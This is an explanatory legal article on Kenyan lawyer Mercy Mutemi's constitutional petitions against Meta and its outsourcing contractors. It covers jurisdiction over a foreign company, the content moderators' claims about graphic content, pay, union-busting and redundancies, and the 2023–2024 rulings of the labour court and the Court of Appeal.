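# Mercy Mutemi's constitutional strategy for holding foreign technology companies to Kenyan rights

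## How can Kenya's Constitution bind a company based abroad?

Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who has sued Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in Nairobi for violating rights in Kenya's 2010 Constitution. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) lists her as appearing through the firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, and Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) quoted her in April 2026, when she was still counsel for the workers. She argues that a private company with its offices in California and Dublin owes constitutional duties to people in Kenya, and that a Kenyan judge can order it to pay when it breaks them.

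The argument has been made in three constitutional petitions, which ask a Kenyan court to declare that someone has violated constitutional rights and to order a remedy. Daniel Motaung, a South African, had worked in Nairobi as a content moderator, deciding whether Facebook posts could stay up. He sued Meta and its outsourcing contractor Sama in the Employment and Labour Relations Court (the labour court) on 10 May 2022, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. On 14 December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, sued Meta in the High Court over hateful posts during the war in Tigray. The High Court has refused to strike out that case, which is still before it, as Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate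 Speech in Ethiopia*. In March 2023 Kiana Monique Arendse and other moderators who were about to lose their jobs at Sama sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor taking over the work, in the labour court. Their group soon grew to more than 180 people, and the court has since joined their case to Motaung's.

### What the Constitution provides

Kenya's Bill of Rights, Chapter Four of the Constitution, applies between private parties as well as between citizen and government, which lawyers call horizontal application. In many countries a bill of rights restrains only the state. Under Article 20(1), Kenya's "binds all State organs and all persons", and Article 260 defines a person to include a company. This is easy to apply to Sama, a Kenyan company with an office in Nairobi. It is harder to apply to Meta, because "all persons" cannot sensibly mean everyone on earth, and Article 20(1) contains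 no test for deciding which foreigners it covers. Most of the litigation so far has been about that gap.

Article 22 lets people sue when their own rights are violated or threatened, and also on behalf of others who cannot act for themselves, for a group or class, or in the public interest. Motaung sued for himself and for current and former moderators at Sama. Sama objected that he was a foreigner living outside Kenya and could not speak for people he had not named. His side cited an earlier High Court decision that non-citizens are also entitled to have their rights protected. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) records that the petitioners in the Ethiopia case sued for themselves, for Facebook's African users as a class, Kenyans included, and in the public interest.

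Under Article 23(3), a court may grant "appropriate relief", including a declaration, an injunction, compensation or a conservatory order, which keeps things as they are until the court decides. Kenya's Supreme Court confirmed in 2021, in a case against the national airports authority, that this list of remedies is open-ended. The Court of Appeal relied on that decision in its judgment on the two labour petitions, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024).

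The moderators' petition seeks far more money than an ordinary dismissal claim would. Kenya's Employment Act caps compensation for unfair termination at twelve months' pay. Motaung's contract gave him 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, so his cap would be 720,000 shillings. In the petition, described in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the moderators ask for the twelve months' pay plus 10 million shillings per moderator for unfair labour practices, 20 million for the violation of constitutional rights, 20 million for damage to mental health, and a further million for each person whom Meta and Majorel refused to hire. They also ask for remedies not normally available in a dismissal claim, such as lifelong treatment and a mental health support system identical to the one at Meta's own headquarters in Menlo Park and Dublin. No court has awarded the sums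 they seek.

A constitutional petition also changes who can be sued. A dismissal claim is brought against the employer, but the procedural rules for constitutional petitions define a respondent as anyone the petitioner accuses of violating or threatening a right, so the petitioner needs no contract with the respondent. In 2014, three High Court judges applied that definition to a private country club and its members. They added that naming someone as a respondent does not settle whether they are liable, and this applies equally to Meta.

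Suing by constitutional petition can also allow temporary orders to last longer. On 20 March 2023, after hearing only the moderators, Justice Mathews Nduma of the labour court halted their redundancies. The court's ordinary rules let such an order run for fourteen days, with one short extension. Meta protested when Nduma extended his until he or a colleague could hear the moderators' application. Mutemi replied that petitions follow their own rules, which set no such limit, and the Court of Appeal upheld the extension as appropriate relief under Article 23. The limits of this advantage are uncertain. In a separate decision, as Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, the same three appeal judges lifted later orders in the moderators' favour, partly because the labour court had not said when they would lapse.

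The labour court's rules also let a worker plead a constitutional right in an ordinary claim, without filing a petition. Mutemi's cases depend on the constitutional right itself, because it gives her a way to reach a company that signed no contract with her clients.

### Meta's objection

Meta began by asking the labour court, on 30 May 2022, to remove it from Motaung's case before any trial, rather than by disputing what had happened in Sama's office. The suit names two Meta companies: Meta Platforms, Inc., a Delaware corporation headquartered in Menlo Park, and Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, in Dublin. Their lawyers argued that neither company resides or trades in Kenya, or has a real or even a virtual presence there.

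They concluded from this that Kenya's Constitution cannot impose duties on companies in America and Ireland, because a state's power stops at its borders, and that Meta therefore cannot have breached it. A Kenyan court that tried to impose such duties, they argued, would intrude on the sovereignty of both countries. Before the Court of Appeal, Meta's counsel cited *Kaunda*, a 2004 decision of South Africa's Constitutional Court, for the rule that a state cannot exercise jurisdiction outside its territory unless international law permits it. *Kaunda* is not a close comparison, because it concerned South Africans under arrest in Zimbabwe, where the feared harm lay outside the court's own country, whereas Motaung says he was harmed in Nairobi.

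Meta also made an argument that did not depend on the territorial one. It never contracted with the moderators. Sama hired them and accepts that it was their employer. Meta argued that because the labour court hears disputes between employers and employees, it could not hear one between the moderators and a third company.

The last issue, which proved important, was how Motaung had served the court papers. Under Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules, a claimant needs the court's permission, called leave, to serve papers on a defendant abroad. The Court of Appeal had held in an earlier case that a court gains authority over a foreign defendant only once those papers arrive. Motaung had not asked for leave, and had given the papers to a Nairobi law firm that had told him it acted for Meta.

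### Mutemi's answer

Mutemi's first argument is that the people whose rights were at stake were in Kenya when the alleged violations happened, wherever Meta is registered. The events took place at Sama's premises in a business park on Mombasa Road in Nairobi, where Sama had brought Motaung from South Africa to work on Facebook's content.

She also argues that Meta is present in Kenya. Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, and Meta earns money from them through advertising, Facebook Pay and Facebook Marketplace. She told the Court of Appeal that Meta also pays Kenya's digital service tax. She relied on a 1981 Kenyan appeal decision that a company doing business in the country places itself under the jurisdiction of its courts.

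Mutemi answers the objection that Meta has no office in Kenya by arguing that a digital company does not need one, and she cites two foreign cases. In *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2017), as she summarised it, the Federal Court of Australia found that an American company carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned significant ongoing revenue from them. In *British Columbia (Attorney General) v Brecknell* (2018), a Canadian appeal court called it formalistic and artificial to separate a company's physical presence from its virtual one. Both cases support her argument that Meta is present in Kenya, but they are less helpful on whether a constitution binds it, because *Valve* concerned consumer law, *Brecknell* concerned an order to hand over records, and neither binds a Kenyan judge.

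The last step is to answer the territorial objection. In a 2021 case against the airline Lufthansa, a Kenyan judge held that a court acts outside its territory only if the violations happened outside it. Under that reasoning, a claim about harm in Nairobi is domestic even if the respondent is based in California.

There are two arguments for binding Meta to Kenya's Constitution. The first is that Meta does business in Kenya, so it is subject to Kenyan law like anyone else. The second is that the harm happened in Kenya, which would hold even if Meta had no Kenyan customers. The second looks stronger to a reader who worries about where "all persons" ends, because it limits the Constitution's reach to injuries on Kenyan soil. But it is harder to apply to Meta than to Sama, which clearly acted in Nairobi. Meta can have violated rights there only if it also acted there, and that depends on how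 far it controlled the moderators' work from abroad.

### The rulings of 2023 and January 2024

Justice Jacob Gakeri gave the first ruling on 6 February 2023. Before turning to his analysis, he set out Motaung's own case, including the argument about Meta's extensive operations in Kenya (Kenya Law, *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others*, 2023). Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, quotes from that part of the ruling but wrongly writes that the argument was among those that convinced the judge.

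In his analysis, Gakeri held that Motaung had to prove that Meta carried on business in Kenya and had not done so. The Companies Act requires a foreign company to register before trading in the country, keep a registered office and file financial statements. Motaung had shown no registered office or address for either Meta company, and most of his documents were unauthenticated printouts from the internet. The court was therefore "not satisfied that it has assumed jurisdiction" over Meta.

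The reasoning can be criticised for treating lawful trading as the only kind of trading. Under this test, a company that sold advertising to Kenyans for years without registering would not be trading in Kenya, and would avoid the courts because it had failed to register. One of the organisations that had joined the case warned of a similar result, saying that Meta's objection would shield multinationals from employment disputes arising in Kenya.

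Meta nevertheless remained in the case. Gakeri thought it premature to remove the company before anyone had examined its dealings with Sama, and he gave Motaung the chance to ask for leave to serve it abroad. The rule on service covers a person outside Kenya who is a "necessary or proper party" to a suit against someone duly served inside Kenya. A claimant can thus sue a local contractor, such as Sama in Nairobi, and serve the foreign company in the same suit without first proving that it trades in the country. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reported that Meta "can be sued", which is a fair description of the outcome if it is not read as a finding about Meta's business in Kenya.

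In the moderators' petition, by contrast, the petitioners asked for leave at the outset, and Nduma granted it on 20 March 2023, along with the temporary orders. Four days later, Meta applied to strike out the case, again without filing an affidavit, the sworn statement that would have put its version of the facts in evidence. The court therefore treated the application as a preliminary objection, which can raise only a pure point of law and requires the judge to assume that everything the other side has pleaded is true.

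On 20 April 2023 Nduma dismissed the objection in terms that went well beyond Gakeri's. He held that the case was not extraterritorial, because the alleged violations took place in Kenya and in a workspace that Meta provided, whether physical or virtual. He also held that privity of contract, meaning a direct contract between the parties, was "not an essential element" where a person with control and authority over another violates that person's rights. This reasoning accepts nearly all of Mutemi's theory, but Nduma was stating the law before the facts had been tested. In the same ruling, he left for trial whether Meta was the moderators' employer and whether it had violated their rights as an employer or as a supervisor in control.

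Meta appealed in both cases and asked the Court of Appeal to pause Motaung's case in the meantime. The court refused on 28 July 2023, in Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), and its reasoning already contained the idea that would decide the appeal. The judges distinguished the labour court's power to hear this kind of dispute, which nobody contested, from Meta's objection that it was a foreign company. They said that objection needed evidence, which should be tested at trial.

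On 23 January 2024, almost a year after first telling Motaung to apply, Gakeri gave him permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland, and by email. According to Nation's *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case*, Gakeri accepted that Motaung had a written contract only with Sama, and described the case against Meta as resting on allegations beyond that contract. The ruling gave Motaung the chance he had sought to show that the Meta companies were "significant actors".

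### What the Court of Appeal decided

The Court of Appeal heard both appeals together in May 2024 and dismissed them on 20 September 2024 ([2024] KECA 1262). Justices Musinga, Asike-Makhandia and Mativo began by saying that they would not address the merits, although both sides had argued them, because the appeals concerned interim rulings made before any trial.

The judges then found that Meta's jurisdictional question "collapses". Meta had argued that it was beyond the Constitution's reach because it was foreign and did no business in Kenya. It called this a question of jurisdiction, but it did not deny that the labour court could hear a dispute of this kind. The judges held that each part of the argument turned on disputed facts: whether Meta does virtual business, whether such business is available in Kenya, whether the alleged violations occurred there, and whether Meta employed the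 moderators. A court cannot settle such facts on an application to strike out, which is meant for hopeless cases. An affidavit would not have saved Meta's application, because the issues were too central to the dispute.

The cases therefore continue with Meta as a party. The court did not hold that Meta is present in Kenya or employed anyone there, and it did not finally hold that the Constitution binds Meta. The judges mentioned *Valve* and *Brecknell* only when summarising Mutemi's submissions, not in their own reasoning. They found no misdirection in the two rulings, but this does not mean they agreed with everything in them, and they did not endorse what Nduma had said about control and privity.

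Press accounts have often overstated the decision. The labour court can try the case and may yet find Meta liable, but Meta can still argue at trial that the Constitution does not apply to it, and it could win on that argument. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* said the decision "means Meta can be held liable" for the moderators' treatment. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) said simply that the court had ruled that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction.

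The appeal judges left some issues for later as questions of fact, but these look partly like questions of law. Suppose the trial shows that Meta has millions of Kenyan users and takes their money, but keeps no office or staff in the country. A court would still have to decide whether a company with that kind of presence is among the "all persons" of Article 20(1). Nduma's 2023 ruling suggests how he might answer, and Mutemi's foreign cases offer some support, but no Kenyan appeal court has yet decided the question in the labour petitions.

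Meta tried to have the Supreme Court take up the question before the trial. It asked Nduma to suspend the moderators' case while it appealed, but he refused. Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reported his ruling that, after the Court of Appeal's judgment, the labour court had to hear the petition. By April 2026, the labour court had ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director who had sworn an affidavit for the company, to face cross-examination. According to Capital FM, the statements that the moderators call misleading include her assertion that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them.

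## How do working conditions become violations of constitutional rights?

Long shifts, low pay and poor medical cover are usually matters for an employment contract and the Employment Act. Since *Anarita Karimi Njeru v Republic* (1979), a petitioner who wants a Kenyan court to treat them as constitutional violations has had to state with reasonable precision which provision each one infringes, and how. Mutemi's clients also face a rule that judges should avoid a constitutional question if they can settle the dispute on another basis, which Kenya's Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. A judge could therefore find under the Employment Act that Sama dismissed people unfairly, without deciding whether it violated their right to dignity.

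The labour court has not yet tried any of the claims below. In June 2023, one of its judges accepted several of them before trial, but Kenya's Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) and left the alleged violations, the moderators' illnesses and their cause for a full hearing. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the court had ruled in favour of 187 moderators. This probably refers to the order that a Meta director face cross-examination, which decided nothing about liability.

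| Right | Main facts alleged | Who pleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27, equality | Majorel's refusal to hire former Sama moderators; weaker support and lower pay than abroad | Both petitions |
| Article 28, dignity | Exposure to graphic content; the redundancies of 2023 | Both petitions |
| Article 30, slavery, servitude and forced labour | Misleading recruitment; dependence on work permits | Motaung only |
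| Article 31, privacy | Monitoring at work | Motaung only |
| Article 36, association | Motaung's dismissal; retaliation against his colleagues | Both petitions |
| Article 41, fair labour practices | Targets, shifts, pay, union rights and redundancy | Both petitions |
| Article 43, health | Psychological injury; inadequate care | Both petitions |

The moderators' petition expressly links the redundancies to Articles 28 and 41, the refusal to hire to Article 27, and poor psychological support to the rights to health and reasonable working conditions. The other pairings in the table are inferences from the facts alleged and the wording of the articles.

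### Targets, safeguards and monitoring

Article 41 gives everyone a right to fair labour practices. It also gives workers rights to fair pay and reasonable working conditions, and to join a union and strike. The Constitution does not define "fair" or "reasonable", so whether working conditions violate Article 41 depends largely on what the work was like.

Mahlet Yilma, an Ethiopian moderator, swore in an affidavit that she had to handle each item in 60 seconds or less, and 500 to 1,000 items a day. She said she was instructed to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video. Her affidavit is summarised in the June 2023 ruling, which Kenya Law published. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, replied that this workload was impossible because it implied a working day of about 16 hours. Her objection holds only for 1,000 items at a full minute each. At that pace 500 items take a little over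 eight hours, and so do 1,000 items at 30 seconds each. If Meta's review tool recorded the time moderators spent on each task, as they say it did, its logs could resolve this dispute. Alwala also swore that Sama did not put anyone on a performance plan or dismiss them because of speed or volume, but the moderators say both counted towards their assessments.

The two sides also disagree about how well Sama protected moderators from what they saw. Alwala listed tools that blurred images, removed colour and muted sound. She said that accredited counsellors were available at all hours, with a session scheduled every two weeks, and that the insurance covered mental health up to 1 million shillings for inpatients and 50,000 for outpatients. The moderators answer that blurring slowed them down and led to wrong decisions, for which they lost marks. They also say that the counsellors were not psychiatrists,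 that group sessions were not confidential, and that the insurance did not cover mental health at all. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports their evidence that the cover was only about 50,000 shillings, or 75,000 for some. The policy documents should settle what the insurance covered.

Meta mainly responds to the complaints about working conditions by saying that it did not employ the moderators, so it could neither grant nor refuse them medical care. Muthoni adds that Meta, Sama and Majorel all say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

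The right to privacy is hard to apply to these working conditions. Motaung alleges violations of workers' privacy, as CNN's *Meta sued in Kenya over exploitation and poor working conditions* reported, and his petition cites Article 31. The published rulings give more detail about monitoring in the other petition, which does not cite Article 31. The moderators in that case say the review tool tracked their movements and counted the time they spent in the bathroom. Sama denies restricting bathroom breaks and says its own managers, not Meta's, tracked the work. Recording someone's output is ordinary supervision, so petitioners claiming a privacy violation would need to show that the monitoring went further than the job required.

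### Evidence of psychological harm

Article 43 gives everyone a right to the highest attainable standard of health. Under the Constitution, the state is supposed to achieve this progressively, which makes it harder to say what a private company must provide. A claim that a company made its workers ill is stronger than a claim that it must pay for the best care available, but the workers would have to prove both the illness and its cause.

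Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who reviewed posts about the war in Tigray, swore that when she first saw a killing on live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor who, she said, could do little but nod and listen. She described nightmares, migraines and insomnia that had lasted ever since. Sama replied that these illnesses, if they existed, did not come from the work.

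When the Court of Appeal considered the case in 2024, Sama's lawyer said the moderators had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia. The patient was Yilma, who saw Dr Pius Kigamwa, a consultant psychiatrist, in October 2021. Kigamwa linked her insomnia to the changing sleeping hours her job required and recommended day shifts. Yilma says she had asked for day shifts in November 2019 and got one week of them. Sama says she asked for only one week. The medical report is better evidence for a complaint about shift patterns than for one about graphic content.

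The moderators later filed medical findings in the labour court, which news outlets reported in December 2024. Dr Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, had examined 140 of the petitioners, according to News Central TV's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. He found that many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and major depression about a year after they stopped moderating. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* put the share with severe PTSD symptoms at 81%. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reported that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope.

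If 81% of 140 people had severe symptoms, that is about 113 people. Even if every petitioner Kanyanya did not examine was healthy, that is still about six in ten of the roughly 185 who sued. This is strong evidence that many petitioners were ill, but weaker evidence of what caused their illness, because Kanyanya saw them only after they had lost their jobs, and some had fled wars at home. Sama may hold the best evidence of the cause, because Alwala swore that wellness professionals assessed recruits' resilience before they began moderating. If records of those assessments show that the recruits were healthy, they would help the moderators prove that the work harmed them.

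### Motaung's dismissal and the redundancies

Sama fired Motaung in 2019 after he led more than 100 fellow moderators in an attempt to organise, according to TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. Motaung says the company was breaking up a union, which would engage Article 36 as well as Article 41. Sama argues in court that it fired him lawfully.

Motaung's dismissal claim depends on why Sama dismissed him. Under the Employment Act, an employer must prove its reason for a dismissal, and union membership is not a fair reason. Motaung can show that the dismissal followed his organising, but Sama could still win on this claim if it proves that it dismissed him for genuine misconduct.

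The moderators similarly argue that their own redundancies in 2023 were retaliation for Motaung's petition, filed eight months before Sama announced them. Arendse swore that after Motaung sued, Sama dismissed many people over minor infractions and moved others onto monthly contracts. Sama says it abolished every moderator's post because it chose to leave content moderation and concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. Meta says it had no role in the redundancies and that nobody has produced evidence that it retaliated.

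The timing alone does not prove retaliation, but one of Sama's admissions helps the moderators argue that their jobs were not truly redundant. Alwala accepted that Sama had extended their last working day to 31 March 2023 because Meta wanted more time for its new contractor to set up, so the work continued without them. Whether the redundancy was real may depend on who employed them, since Sama no longer needed moderators but Meta still did.

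Moderators have since organised, and more than 150 formed a union in May 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that, in a separate case, a Kenyan court held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling helps to establish that moderators have the right to unionise, but it has no bearing on why Sama fired Motaung.

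### Equal safeguards and equal pay

The moderators make two complaints under Article 27. One is that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, rejected applicants because they had worked at Sama. The moderators say some of them received messages giving this as the reason. Majorel replied that Yilma's evidence contained only an email acknowledging her application, and that Majorel was free to set its own hiring criteria. Meta denied any involvement in its contractors' recruitment. A message giving the reason would be direct evidence of a blacklist, but the moderators would still have to persuade the court that a former employer is a ground of discrimination. Article 27 does not name it, although the article's list of grounds is open-ended.

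The other complaint is that moderators in Nairobi have weaker protection than those in Meta's operations abroad. Mutemi argues that the safeguards given to moderators in Dublin should apply everywhere, and her clients want the court to order the same mental health support in Nairobi. The argument is strong because footage of a killing is no less harmful to someone who watches it in Kenya, and lower living costs cannot justify weaker protection.

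They can, however, help to justify lower wages, so a court could order equal safeguards without ordering equal pay. According to Muthoni, the moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour while people doing the same work elsewhere earned $18 to $20. The April 2023 ruling published by Kenya Law shows that they asked the court to declare their pay too low for the work and its risks, and to set it at 400,000 shillings a month, backdated to when each of them started, rather than to order Dublin wages as such. At the exchange rate of early 2023, that is about $18 an hour for a 40-hour week, so in practice they are asking for something close to parity. Motaung more explicitly sought the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, CNN reported.

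Both comparisons need evidence about who employs the moderators in Dublin. A Meta employee at headquarters may receive better care than a contractor's moderator in the same city, and Meta could then argue that the difference comes from outsourcing, not from where people work. Meta also says it may buy services from any contractor it likes, and that Kenyan courts should rarely interfere with that choice.

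### Is it forced labour or trafficking?

Article 30 prohibits slavery, servitude and forced labour. Motaung pleads it, but the moderators had not done so when the court ruled in April 2023. It appears neither in the list of articles at the head of the ruling nor in the declaration the moderators requested. The list of Employment Act sections also omits section 4, which bans forced labour. The moderators still described their experience in similar terms. Gebrekidan swore to "slave like conditions", and The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reported that the petitioners said they had been trafficked into forced labour. Unless the moderators have since amended their petition, the court will consider Article 30 only because of Motaung's petition, which also covers them.

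He also pleads Article 25, under which no law can limit freedom from slavery and servitude. Article 25 does not mention forced labour, and slavery and servitude are harder to prove because they involve much deeper control over a person's life.

The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. The organisation's experts read "penalty" broadly enough to include a threat to have a migrant deported. Poverty alone generally does not make work forced, even when it leaves someone with little choice but to take a bad job.

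The Palermo Protocol, a United Nations treaty of 2000, defines trafficking as an act, such as recruiting or transporting someone; by a means, such as force, deception or the abuse of a position of vulnerability; for the purpose of exploitation, which includes forced labour. If the trafficker used one of those means, the victim's consent is no defence. Kenya's Counter-Trafficking in Persons Act of 2010 makes trafficking a crime on much the same terms. Motaung's case is civil, so the court can find a violation of Article 30 without convicting anyone under that Act.

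Recruitment is the easiest part to establish. Sama brought Motaung from South Africa, and Yilma flew from Ethiopia to Nairobi on 27 April 2019 to work for the company.

The evidence of deception is also good, at least in Yilma's case. She says she answered an advertisement for Amharic-speaking call centre agents that offered more than $500, a flight, a month's accommodation and help with a work permit. Successful applicants had to be ready to move within ten days. Her offer letter, dated four days before she flew, called the job "Content Moderator", but she says nobody explained what that meant until her training in Nairobi. Motaung's case includes a similar claim that advertisements hid the graphic nature of the work, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. Sama replies that the offer letter named the job, that trainees saw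 samples of the content, and that they were free to turn the work down. That reply is weak when a trainee saw the samples only after moving to another country.

Coercion is harder to prove. Many of the moderators could stay in Kenya only while they had the job. Some were refugees, and the Ethiopians among them feared reprisals at home because they had removed propaganda during the war. Yilma says her foreigner identity card expired in September 2022 and that Sama repeatedly promised to renew it but did not. These facts show the moderators were vulnerable, but forced labour requires someone to use that vulnerability to keep them working. Many countries tie a migrant's permit to an employer, and this alone does not make a job forced labour. Sama says that those who wanted to leave before the extended closing date could do so, and that foreign staff had a contractual right to travel home. Evidence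 that managers threatened to cancel permits, kept passports or demanded repayment from people who resigned would make the claim much stronger.

Trafficking also requires an exploitative purpose. Sama may have disguised the job because an honest description would have attracted few applicants. That would be deceptive, and perhaps an unfair labour practice, but it would not show that Sama recruited people intending to force them to work.

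Another difficulty is that the moderators asked the court to give them their jobs back and to stop Majorel from refusing to hire them for the same work. Sama can argue that people do not ask to return to forced labour, which may be why the moderators' petition left out Article 30. The moderators could answer that a refugee facing deportation may want to keep even a job that is making them ill. That is plausible, but it implies that the threat of deportation kept them working, and Motaung would still have to show that Sama or Meta used that threat.

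## Who answers for workers when the work is outsourced?

The moderators signed contracts with Sama, and Sama says it was their only employer. If the labour court agrees, Meta had no duty to consult them before their jobs ended, and they may have to seek compensation mainly from a contractor that has left content moderation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, complained in November 2026 that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing the contractor. Mutemi is the organisation's executive director (*Meet Mercy Mutemi, the bold lawyer taking on big tech companies*, Business Daily).

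According to Sama, two contracts separated Meta from the moderators who reviewed its posts. Sama's vice-president, Annpeace Alwala, swore that Meta had outsourced the work to Sama's parent company, which then subcontracted it to the Kenyan company. When a judge first considered who employed the moderators, in June 2023, none of the companies had shown him either contract.

### The redundancies of January 2023

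On 10 January 2023 Sama called the moderators to a meeting and told them it was giving up content moderation. About 260 people would lose their jobs at the end of February, later postponed to the end of March. Sama offered the legal minimum of fifteen days' pay for each year of service, plus an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of counselling. The moderators say they could collect their money only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company.

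Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to give a month's notice of redundancies and to choose fairly whom to lay off. The moderators say the January letters were really dismissal letters and that nobody consulted them. Sama says it held four consultation meetings and had no selection to make because it abolished every moderator's post. The moderators reply that those meetings took place after Sama had decided to cut their jobs and covered only the terms of their departure.

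Sama has also given different reasons for the redundancies. It told the moderators by letter that it had chosen to concentrate on computer vision. Mahlet Yilma, one of the moderators, swore that managers at the January meeting blamed Meta for refusing to renew the contract, which Alwala denies. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, another moderator, pointed to a notice in which Sama told the Nairobi labour office that it had lost its contracts. If Meta did end the arrangement, that would explain the redundancies but would not make Meta responsible for them, because a customer that changes supplier does not normally dismiss the old supplier's staff.

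The work went to Majorel. Gebrekidan cited correspondence from 13 January in which, she said, Meta and Sama were already discussing the "ramp of the new vendors". The 43 people who first filed the petition complained of a blacklist at Majorel and that Sama had got rid of them for organising a union, according to Nairobi News' *43 sacked Facebook moderators sue Meta in Kenya*.

In a separate case in June 2026, the labour court held that an employer must prove that a job truly became unnecessary, as Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) reported. Sama would find this much easier to prove than Meta would, so the redundancy claim could depend on which company counts as the employer.

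### Control instead of a contract

Mutemi argues that Meta must answer for the moderators' treatment because it controlled their work. Her clients say Meta was their employer under the Employment Act because it provided the work, software, rules and money for their salaries, and monitored how they worked. They also say Meta violated their constitutional rights whether or not it employed them, an argument that Justice Nduma's April 2023 ruling supports.

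Only an employer has to justify a redundancy, so the claim over the lost jobs can succeed against Meta only if Meta was an employer of the workers. The claims about graphic content and mental health could succeed against Meta even if Sama was the only employer.

Most of the evidence of control concerns Meta's review software, SRT. Gebrekidan swore that SRT recorded moderators' time and breaks, gave them one item after another to judge, and scored their accuracy, and that Sama's managers merely copied the results onto payslips. Alwala agreed that moderators could do the work only through SRT and that they followed Meta's policies, but insisted that Sama enforced the quality standards.

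The moderators also rely on Meta's website, which called firms like Sama its "partners". This is weak evidence, because companies often call their suppliers partners. The same passage said these firms "employ over 15,000 reviewers", which supports Meta's case.

### The ruling of June 2023

Justice Byram Ongaya briefly took over the moderators' petition while Nduma was on leave. On 2 June 2023 he ruled on their request for orders to protect them until the trial (Kenya Law, [2023] KEELRC 1398).

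He began with the Employment Act, which defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and includes that person's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". He then turned to *Cable & Wireless v Muscat* (2006), in which England's Court of Appeal held that employment consists essentially of an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control, even if someone else passes on the wages.

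Ongaya found that Meta owned the moderation work and supplied the digital workspace for it. Meta also set the rules, measured each moderator's performance and used those measurements to calculate the pay it provided. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided office space, much as a personnel department would. He concluded that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent, which made Sama an employer too under the Act's definition.

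He reached these findings without any sworn evidence from Meta. He had struck out its affidavit, partly because it was dated a month after Meta filed it and lacked the authentication he required for a document sworn in Ireland. He also struck out Majorel's affidavits, because the advocates' body had confirmed that the lawyer who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. Ongaya noted that Meta's affidavit had mostly made legal points, which its lawyers had argued anyway. But it had also included a factual denial that Meta had any influence over the redundancies.

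Some of the law Ongaya cited also favoured Meta. In *Everret Aviation* (2013), a Kenyan judge had held that control over a worker no longer settles who the employer is, and that the paperwork and the method of payment are critical. Sama signed the letter extending Gebrekidan's contract and issued the payslips. Ongaya answered that her original offer did not identify an employer. He also said that Sama had signed the later letter as Meta's agent, but that assumes what the moderators had to prove.

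Ongaya also held that Meta might owe the moderators two separate duties. The first, an employer's duty, comes mainly from the Employment Act. The second, the duty of whoever owns or occupies a workplace, comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007, which protects everyone lawfully present there. Meta could therefore owe the second duty even if it employed nobody in Nairobi.

The workplace Ongaya had in mind was a piece of software, which does not fit easily within the Act's definitions. The Act defines an owner as someone who receives the rents or profits of premises, which describes the landlord of Sama's office much better than the maker of SRT. Its definition of an occupier, anyone in "actual occupation" of a workplace, fits the maker a little better. Ongaya accepted that the law might need improvement for digital work, but thought it could already cover such work.

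He then granted nearly everything the moderators had asked for. He stopped the redundancies and extended any contract that would expire before judgment. He also ordered Meta and Sama to provide psychiatric care and to regularise the immigration status of foreign moderators. Meta could use Majorel in the region only if the petitioners kept their jobs on terms at least as good.

### Why the Court of Appeal set it aside

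Meta, Sama and Majorel appealed and won. On 20 September 2024, three judges of Kenya's Court of Appeal set Ongaya's ruling aside "in its entirety" and dismissed the moderators' application ([2024] KECA 1152). The same judges refused that day to release Meta from the two labour petitions.

The appeal judges' main objection was that Ongaya had decided the case before the trial. They thought he "was actually writing a final judgment". A judge who is asked for a temporary order has to consider whether the applicants have a good enough case, whether they face harm that money could not repair and, if in doubt, which side would suffer more. That calls for only a "very limited analysis of the facts", because nobody has yet cross-examined the witnesses. But Ongaya had interpreted the contracts, identified the employer and found that the work had made some moderators ill.

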